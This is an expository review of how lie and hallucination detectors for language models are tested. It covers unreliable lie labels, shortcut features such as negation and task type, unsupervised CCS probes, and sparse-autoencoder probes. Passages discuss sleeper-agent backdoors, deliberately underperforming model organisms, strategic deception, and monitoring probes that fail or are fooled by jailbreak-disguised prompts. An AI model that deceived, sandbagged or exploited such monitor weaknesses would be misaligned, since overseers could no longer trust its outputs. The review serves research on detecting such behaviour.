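A person can check a hallucination label by looking up the facts, but to label a lie they also have to know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes otherwise. But the training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex with no belief behind it. The transcript is the same in all three cases, and a good lie detector should flag only the first.

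Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Part of their criticism concerns tests used for the Apollo probe.

Much of what looks like deception may be reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by checking whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is plainly sceptical. The same doubt applies to sleeper agents and to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The probe that detected sleeper agents so well may be excellent at spotting a trained response to a trigger, which would be little evidence that it can detect a model that is scheming.

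A dishonesty label may also be wrong because the model is roleplaying. In one prompt from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as if writing a short story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would probably write such prompts, "AI safety researcher" was a very common answer. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as they acknowledge, asking about a prompt's origin may itself trigger the suspicion that a researcher wrote it.

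A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, but a simple request to stop roleplaying almost always worked with the characters from MASK. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which suggests that it wasn't just obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake.

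These cases depend on the view that a system believes something to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. This works for animals because we know roughly what they want, so we can infer what they believe from their actions. With a language model, we are unsure what it wants as well as what it believes. A chat model also does little except talk, so when two of its statements conflict, there may be no action to show which one it believes.

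Cooney and colleagues allow that a detector could be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour and not specifically to lying. That seems right for an auditor who only needs to know where to look. But if a paper claims to detect lies, its labels have to support a claim about what the model believes.

### What audits of the labels found

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and concluded that none had good enough evidence of what the models believe to test a detector meant to support confident claims about belief. For three families, including the widely used AuditBench, the makers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The makers of one of these families, a set of models that deliberately underperform, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." Three other families had passed tests,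 but a learned pattern could also explain the results.

The best evidence was for Gender Secret, a family of models trained to assume that the user is male or female and to deny knowing the user's gender. Its makers had tested whether the assumption influenced answers to new questions, but when Cooney and colleagues wrote harder questions, the original "female" model assumed a male user 23% of the time.

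Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are also unreliable. Before any special training, it answered yes when Cooney and colleagues asked whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours it had not been trained to have, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Researchers who use this model's confessions as labels will therefore include many false ones.

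The team also audited labels directly in one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of tests for lie detectors. This part uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. If a model answers correctly when the question is phrased innocently but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose, the wrong answer counts as a lie. The labels therefore depend on the answer key, which comes from an earlier question set called WMDP. An automated checker, a language model without the usual training to refuse such questions, flagged problems with about 30% of the WMDP questions, mostly wrong keys. In the Liars' Bench transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, the checker flagged the key as wrong for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

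The imbalance makes sense because a model may switch between two defensible answers to an ambiguous question for no particular reason, and the rule counts the switch as a lie. If all the disputed "lies" were honest, all the "honest" labels were right, and the errors were random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.83 under the earlier formula. Detectors score poorly in many parts of Liars' Bench, and bad labels could be part of the reason in this part.

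How large a part is unclear, and Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain about the effect. Their checker also makes mistakes. In another team's version of the same test, it flagged only one label as clearly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct. It did mark 15 other questions as possibly ambiguous. The problem may therefore lie in how one version of the data was produced rather than in the idea behind the test.

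Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar labelling problem in data they had made themselves, though they tested models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied, not internal-signal detectors. They first labelled answers by simple rules, such as whether a model changed its answer to agree with the user. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently because it seems to be its own.

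One cause was ordinary randomness. Adding a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer towards that opinion and sometimes away from it, but the rule counted every change towards it as sycophancy. The revised labels are probably better, but only one human annotator checked them, comparing at most ten examples of each type with GPT-5's verdicts. Agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

### Proving a lie takes a lie detector

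Cooney and colleagues point out that it would be circular to solve this problem by testing only on lies where the hidden belief is certain, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Such a test set contains only lies that some method can already expose, and a detector may do better on those than on lies that nobody can verify.

A model's written reasoning is the most convenient evidence for a label, and a written intention to mislead the user leaves little doubt. But Smith and colleagues note that labelling by written reasoning alone marks a model as honest whenever it deceives in a way it does not write about. A probe that responds to words about deceiving would then look like a probe for deception, while correct detections of unwritten deception would be counted as false alarms.

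Cooney and colleagues relied mainly on written reasoning, but they also looked for evidence in the models' behavior. One organism believes that the user is female. It used the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is close to the kind of action that Smith and colleagues find missing from ordinary chat, since the model uses the belief without stating it. On new questions where gender mattered, the organisms built on the newer of two Qwen models relied on the intended gender in 78% of cases, and those built on the older one did so in 60%. Some of the remaining answers may not have needed the belief.

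This kind of check works for beliefs that affect many small choices, and gender in French is an unusually convenient case. A check is harder to design for a model that misrepresents the strength of evidence. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, about a lie-detection contest, notes that the lies were often claims a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. It adds that a judge weaker than the model may be of little use once lies involve weighing evidence.

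Cooney and colleagues also raise the untested possibility that a lie one method can expose is easier for other methods to expose. If so, requiring more proof of belief would make the labels more trustworthy but the test easier.

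## Looking for shortcuts in the test data

Even with perfect labels, a detector can score well for the wrong reason. If some other feature of the test data happens to predict the label, the detector may have learned that feature, called a shortcut, and will then fail on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. An image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may sort pictures by their background, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. A person can check the background of a photograph, but nobody can tell which feature a probe uses by looking at 8,192 numbers. The tester has to change the suspected feature while keeping the correct label the same, or measure how well the feature predicts the label without using activations.

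### Truth detectors and the word "not"

Researchers ran into this problem with some of the first detectors. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network that uses a language model's activations at one layer to estimate whether a statement is true. They compiled 6,084 short statements on six topics. For five topics, they took facts from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row.

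SAPLMA's first tests guarded against one shortcut by training the network on five topics and testing it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning which words go with true statements about, say, cities. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. A control network of the same kind, trained on sentence vectors from the older and smaller language model BERT, got 54%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the signal SAPLMA used was not obvious from just any representation of the text.

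But almost all the statements were affirmative, and holding out a topic doesn't change that. Two of the paper's illustrative sentences contain a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and SAPLMA gave both a low probability of being true, but a detector that simply treated negation as a sign of falsehood would have done the same.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this directly. They rebuilt SAPLMA for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar accuracy on the original statements. Then they negated some of them, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. These are the accuracies for scientific facts:

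| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes in the middle column did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, which would give about 17% at the last layer. A probe that classified every negated sentence as false would get about 50%. The results fall between the two, so neither explanation fully fits, but a probe that had learned a general representation of truth would not have scored 41%. The probes in the right-hand column also did poorly, even though their training data included 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test facts.

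The team kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer, which favors SAPLMA, so careless work is an unlikely explanation. SAPLMA's published accuracy had roughly held up on a new model, but the interpretation of that accuracy had not.

The failure on negated statements turned out to be fixable. *Truth is Universal*, a later paper that addressed it, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected more negated examples to give better probes, but they doubted that this would settle the matter, because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of. For such statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online", so a probe that detected either of those would look just as good as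 one that detected truth.

### A method that needs no labels

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, tries to get around labels entirely. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe reads the activations for each text and gives the probability that it is true: p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. If the model knows the answer, the two probabilities should add up to 1 and one of them should be near 0. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, penalises departures from both. For one question it is

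loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

and training minimises the average over all questions. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If the probe hedges with 0.5 for both, the first term vanishes but the second is 0.25. The minimum of zero requires a 1 and a 0, in either order.

One of the two texts ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", a difference unrelated to truth. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any lean towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the team used whichever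 reading scored higher on the test set, which means a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

The weakness is that the formula has no term for truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimise the loss by tracking any feature that divides the questions in two, such as whether the text contains the word "banana". If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, every pair has a loss of exactly zero, just as if the probe had found the right answers.

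The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. So the team planted some features in the data and checked what the probes learned. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and CCS recovered the sentiment well. Then they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, now sorted the reviews by the added word with 100% accuracy.

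Farquhar and colleagues concede that no real dataset looks like that, but their next experiment is more worrying. They inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again choosing at random whether she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS learned Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The prompt had introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so the model had some reason to adopt her opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the team had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result. But in a topic-classification task, the prompt described only Alice's general position, without stating her answer, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the examples about companies.

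Two other unsupervised methods, which look for clusters or for the main direction of variation, also picked out the planted features instead of knowledge. This suggests that the problem comes less from the CCS loss than from searching for whatever is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same problem in the original method, which subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference within a pair and then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

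Levinstein and Herrmann found a shortcut they had not planted. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b with pairs like "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". At one layer the loss fell to 0.003, close to perfect, but accuracy was only 57%. The average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect the word "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann's design may partly explain that failure. The probes they reported were small neural networks, whereas the main method of Burns and colleagues is linear. After the averages have been subtracted, a linear probe's raw scores have the same mean for both kinds of statement, so it could hardly have separated them this cleanly. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried several variants and never got above 57% accuracy, and Burns and colleagues got only 62% on GPT-J, the one model they tested with the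 same basic architecture.

### A score that mostly reflects the task

Later detectors have subtler versions of the problem because big test sets often combine several kinds of material. The best worked-out example is ReDeEP, a 2025 hallucination detector for models that answer from documents supplied in the prompt. It measures how much the model attends to those documents and how strongly the parts of the network associated with stored knowledge change the result. It gives a high hallucination score when attention is low and the change is large.

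ReDeEP's main test was RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. The answers come from question answering, news summarisation and "data-to-text", which means describing a business from a structured list of facts. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reran ReDeEP on answers from Llama 2 7B and reproduced the published result, getting an AUROC of 0.7324 compared with the original 0.7325.

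The team then tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It uses neither the answer's text nor the activations, and its AUROC was 0.7119.

The rule works because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Over the whole of RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. With equally large tasks, those rates would give the rule an AUROC of 0.67. In the test portion the contrast is sharper. The published precision and recall figures correspond to these counts:

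| Task | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 |
| Total | 226 | 224 |

The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 sound ones (87.9%). For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is the mean of these two rates, which is 0.712.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one hallucinated and one sound answer, in which the detector scores the hallucinated answer higher. These totals therefore also show where ReDeEP's score comes from. There are 50,624 such pairs, and in 73% of them the two answers come from different tasks. The overall and per-task scores imply that ReDeEP ranked the hallucinated answer higher in about 80% of the pairs from different tasks, but in only 55% of the pairs from the same task. Counting ties as half, the rule gets 79% of the different-task pairs right and 50%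 of the same-task pairs.

A good detector would also do well on the mixed pairs, since data-to-text answers really do contain more hallucinations. The same-task pairs are the ones that distinguish it from the rule, and there ReDeEP is about five points better than a coin toss. The pattern is similar for the other two models that Dubanowska and colleagues broke down by task:

| AUROC | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
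|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, data-to-text | 0.395 | 0.668 | 0.508 |
| ReDeEP, question answering | 0.636 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| ReDeEP, summaries | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.559 |
| ReDeEP, all tasks together | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| Task rule, all tasks together | 0.712 | 0.809 | 0.728 |

In every column, the combined score is higher than any of the three scores it combines. (Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.708 for the rule on Llama 3 8B.) ReDeEP also has a version that scores longer chunks of text, which reached 0.746 on Llama 2 7B, so its lead over the rule is sometimes larger than 0.02.

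None of this proves that ReDeEP responds to the task itself. Dubanowska and colleagues did show that Llama 2 7B's activations contain information about the task, since a linear probe on them recognised the data-to-text prompts without error. They don't blame RAGTruth, whose creators had reported results for each task separately. The problem arose when later papers combined the tasks' results into one number.

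ReDeEP has settings that someone must choose for each dataset, though it isn't trained on labels in the usual sense. On Dolly, a second collection of answers, its AUROC with Llama 3 8B was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50, which is chance, with settings chosen on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using the Dolly settings lowered AUROC much less, from 0.754 to 0.723. This fits the idea that the RAGTruth settings suited that dataset's mix of tasks rather than hallucination in general, but the Dolly result is uncertain. The published recall matches 33 out of 38, so there may have been as few as 38 hallucinated answers, and even the 0.62 could be partly luck.

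### When the text gives the answer away

Sometimes the wording alone reveals the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for such giveaways in an evaluation of 22 detection methods, 12 models and 6 datasets. Four of the datasets supply right and wrong answers instead of letting a model write its own. They report that the prompts in these four contain both answers.

Their control is a text-only score that compares the words of the two answers, giving rare words more weight. The table compares this score with SAPLMA and with DRIFT, the pair's new probe, which reads how activations change between four of the upper layers. The model is Llama 3.3 70B.

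| Dataset | Text-only control | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (ready-made answers) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal (ready-made) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (ready-made) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (ready-made) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench (model-written) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (model-written) | not given | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, a method that doesn't use the model at all beats DRIFT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat any detector that scores within 0.05 of the control as exploiting the text. That inference is a little too strong, because two methods can get similar scores for different reasons, and SAPLMA's score of 0.54 shows that a probe can fail to pick up an obvious cue in the text.

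The control is also odd. The paper's formula compares the wrong answer with the reference answer, so it gives the right and wrong answers the same score and can't tell them apart. The code presumably compares each answer with the reference, which is a reasonable measure of what the text reveals if the prompt really contains the right answer. But if a detector is given only a question and one answer, it has no reference to compare with, and a control based on the answer alone, such as its length, would be fairer.

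Better evidence comes from a rerun of DRIFT on HaluEval in which the model wrote its own answers. AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Shortcuts in the test data may not explain the whole drop, because a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than those ChatGPT was asked to make. Either way, the 0.96 was a poor guide to DRIFT's performance on the model's own answers.

The supervised probes still performed well on HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over all twelve models. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but the text-only control scored 0.77 on the same data. One of the paper's figures puts the control at about 0.50 on model-written answers, which would make the probes' advantage nearly three times as large as in the table. HaluBench also mixes several domains, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't give scores for each,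 so the check that weakened ReDeEP's result still has to be done here.

### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark and say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. But their results table lists 0.39 for a method called PRISM and 0.78 for one of their own, which measures how much the activations vary across ten sampled answers. The 0.78 would mean that RAGTruth is not hopeless, unless it is a mistake, in which case readers may doubt the other numbers too.

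I would be slow to dismiss any method because of a low score here. Only Llama 3.3 70B ran all 22 methods, and some of the rivals are simplified reconstructions. SAPLMA appears as a logistic regression instead of a neural network, and HalluShift is reduced to a single number comparing two layers. According to an appendix, all text generation also took the most probable next word every time. If so, ten sampled answers would be identical, and methods that look for disagreement among samples would find none. That might explain why INSIDE, the method behind EigenScore, scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets, when EigenScore scored 0.67 to 0.75 with a model judge's labels in the re-evaluation by Janiak and colleagues. The 0.78 doesn't fit this explanation, since it also depends on the samples differing, so the appendix may be inaccurate.

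The pair included their own probe, DRIFT, in the comparison. Bias in its favor, at least, is not much of a worry, because they report that it does no better than SAPLMA, which is three years older.

Dubanowska and colleagues got higher scores on RAGTruth even within a single task. With Llama 2 7B, their logistic-regression probes reached 0.69 on question answering, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. Those figures depend on a favorable choice of layer. At the layer that did best across all tasks together, similar probes scored 0.57, 0.56 and 0.60. Their AUROCs often equal the recall to the last digit, which suggests that they were computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores, and that usually lowers the AUROC. The true within-task figure is probably modest but above chance.

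Sample size explains only part of the difference. *PARALLAX* used 500 RAGTruth answers and set aside a fifth for testing, so its test set had about 31 hallucinated answers. With a test set that small, an AUROC near 0.5 would be uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, so DRIFT's 0.47 is compatible with 0.59 but not 0.69.

A likelier cause is whether the probed model generated the answers itself. Dubanowska and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B on its own answers. None of the twelve models in *PARALLAX* generated any of the original RAGTruth answers, so Llama 3.3 70B was processing other models' text. Any trace that a hallucination leaves in the model that generates it may be missing from a model that only processes the text.

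The mix of tasks may matter too. If the 500 answers had included data-to-text, a trained probe should have scored well above chance just by recognising the task. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, so they may have left out data-to-text, which would have removed the shortcut. If they included it, a score of 0.47 is hard to explain without a fault in the experiment.

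### Confidence in place of truth

Some shortcuts are in the model rather than the test data. A model may recall a popular myth as easily as a fact, and a probe that responds to easy recall would then label the myth as true. This may have happened with the method that scored 0.78 on RAGTruth. It scored 0.27, far below chance, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the model repeats these myths confidently, so its activations vary little from one sample to the next, while on other datasets low variation goes with correct answers. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a probe trained on TruthfulQA should have learned to associate low variation with wrong answers.

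von Klinski and colleagues ran a cleaner test on lie detectors. They showed Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by examples of questions answered wrongly. The model then found a false answer to the next question more probable than the true one. A probe that reads truth should still prefer the true answer, and a probe that reads probability should prefer the false one. The probe built on *Truth is Universal* and related work, in a version adapted to chat, passed with an AUROC of 1.000. So did Did-You-Lie. The Apollo probe scored 0.399, which means that it preferred the false answer more often than not.

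### Obedience in place of honesty

The same team tested two other possible shortcuts. In one test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to voice it. In the other, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

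They also built a larger test from 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version, each false answer follows the persona's instructions and each true answer follows the instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the instructions alone reveal the label. In the second version, both answers follow the persona's instructions. These are AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones:

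| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Character's belief | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| *Truth is Universal* type, for chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes score well when the instructions differ but fall below chance when they match. This is unsurprising for the Apollo probe, because its training examples differed only in the instruction. The DolusChat probe was trained on true and false replies to the same instructions, and its score hardly changed. But it did worst of all on the formatting rule, rating the correct answer as less honest in about 97% of pairs. The third probe made the same mistake despite being trained on negated statements.

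Von Klinski and colleagues label any answer that contradicts the assistant's normal beliefs as a lie, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. They do so because the user sees the same falsehood either way. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the Apollo probe to detect strategic deception, so the persona results count less against it. The formatting test is stronger evidence against the probe, since no reasonable definition of dishonesty makes "(13)" the dishonest answer.

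The new probe's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because its training data included questions where the instructions demand a false answer. The team chose those questions to separate truth from obedience and probability. The persona test is better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

A detector can pass all of these targeted tests and still fail another. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on the tests for probability, the character's belief and the formatting rule, but only 0.171 on the personas with matching instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that another, unidentified shortcut is probably responsible.

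## Comparing a new detector with simpler and older ones

A team can use sound labels and data free of shortcuts and still report a misleading gain if the baseline (the method the new detector has to beat) is weak. Suppose the new detector scores 0.85 and the baseline scores 0.80, a gain of 0.05. If an afternoon's work raises the baseline to 0.84, the gain falls to 0.01, even though the new detector's score hasn't changed.

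The best-documented case concerns probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Several teams hoped these would beat ordinary probes, and early results suggested they did.

### Probes on sparse features

The most-tested SAEs, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, turn each activation vector into a list of about 16,000 to a million feature values, almost all of them zero. Training an SAE takes no labels, because it only has to learn to rebuild the original vector from the few nonzero values. Many features have a recognisable meaning. One in Gemma 2 9B, for example, responds to mentions of living rooms.

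To build an SAE probe for harmful requests, a tester runs labelled prompts through the model and the SAE, then computes a gap for each feature:

gap = | average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts |

The tester keeps the features with the largest gaps, perhaps 16 or 128, and trains a logistic regression on only those. A dense probe uses every number in the original activation vector. The SAE loses some information, but a probe with 16 meaningful inputs has fewer ways to fit noise, so it might need less data and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

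Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported early signs of such an advantage in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests about bioweapons. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, classifiers using SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those using raw activations. The SAE classifiers did as well or slightly better on other synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on a dataset the team calls "human".

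The team asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They also called raw activations a strong baseline and noted that using features makes a classifier considerably more complex. They had trained their SAEs on extra biology text, an advantage that an off-the-shelf SAE would lack.

### Would a practitioner pick the SAE probe?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B. The probes predict, for example, whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies the next. The team tried five methods on the dense activations: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each method, they tried ten settings and kept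 the one that did best on validation data.

They then measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. On each task, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the five baselines available and once with SAE probes added. These made-up scores for a single task illustrate the procedure:

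| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.89 on the test set. With it, the practitioner picks the SAE probe for its validation score of 0.91 but gets 0.87 on the test set, so adding the option lowers the test score by 0.02. If the team had picked methods by their test scores, adding an option could only have raised the best score or left it unchanged, so no new method could have looked harmful.

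The SAE probes came first in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't find that surprising, because they had used balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, and dense probes have little trouble under those conditions. They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and making one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes now came first in validation on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score still did not meaningfully improve. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this makes validation scores unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

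They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered data, which in three cases meant data in another language. The SAE probe often performed worse than logistic regression, the reverse of Anthropic's result on translated prompts. The living-room feature, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 at recognising English sentences that mention a living room, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all.

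### Reading the whole prompt

All of those probes read only the last token of the prompt. Bricken and colleagues had found their advantage using max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. This suits SAE features because a feature is usually zero, so its maximum shows whether its concept came up at all.

The Anthropic team max-pooled the raw activations too, which probably made the comparison unfair even though the pooling method was the same. A single entry in an activation vector rarely means anything by itself, so taking each entry's maximum combines numbers from unrelated tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried max-pooling raw activations, and it worked poorly.

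They therefore gave the dense side a better way to read the whole prompt, an attention-pooled probe. It learns two lists of weights. One, v, scores each token as an ordinary probe would, and the other, q, determines how much each token counts:

score = sum over tokens of [ share of token t × (v · hₜ) ]

share of token t = exp(q · hₜ) / sum over all tokens of exp(q · h)

Suppose the informative word is in the middle of a three-token prompt, where v gives the tokens scores of 1, 5 and −1 and q gives them 0, 3 and 0. The shares are then about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the overall score is about 4.5. A probe that read only the last token would score the prompt −1.

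The better baseline removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins:

| SAE probes read | Dense baselines read | Tasks won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens (max-pooled) | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Either (attention-pooled), chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Someone who stopped at the middle row could have reported a ninefold improvement, although much of it came from letting only one side read the whole prompt. These percentages come from small counts, though. The team says this experiment covered 60 randomly chosen tasks, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If those counts are right, the better baseline changed the winner on only five tasks.

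The Anthropic result may still be correct for Anthropic's data. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to the bioweapons prompts, and they acknowledge that these could be among the few datasets where SAE probes perform better. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

In research notes published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE probes on a task closer to real monitoring, deciding whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Four jailbreaks appeared in the training data and two others only in the final test. The researchers also turned harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request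 contains, and used some of these changes only in the test.

A dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the 3,850 test prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

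The team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see whether the SAE was losing something important. AUROC was 0.002 lower than for probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The SAE seems to discard information that matters mainly in unfamiliar cases. Bricken and colleagues had seen a hint of this in one of their tests, where the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct did about as well by itself as the features.

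The dense probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could at best have tied it. The result still deserves some weight because the team had built the SAEs and expected them to help on unfamiliar prompts, so any bias toward their own method would have favored the SAE probes. Partly because of this result, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

The DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues are not fully independent, however. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both. Both teams worked mainly with layer 20 of a version of Gemma 2 9B, and both used SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection or derived from it. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs.

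### The case for sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the dense baselines did best there, and that choice may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. A concept might correspond to one clean feature at another layer but be spread over many features at layer 20. A dense probe can still combine those features, whereas an SAE probe limited to 16 may miss most of them. Using validation data to select the layer separately for each method would be fairer.

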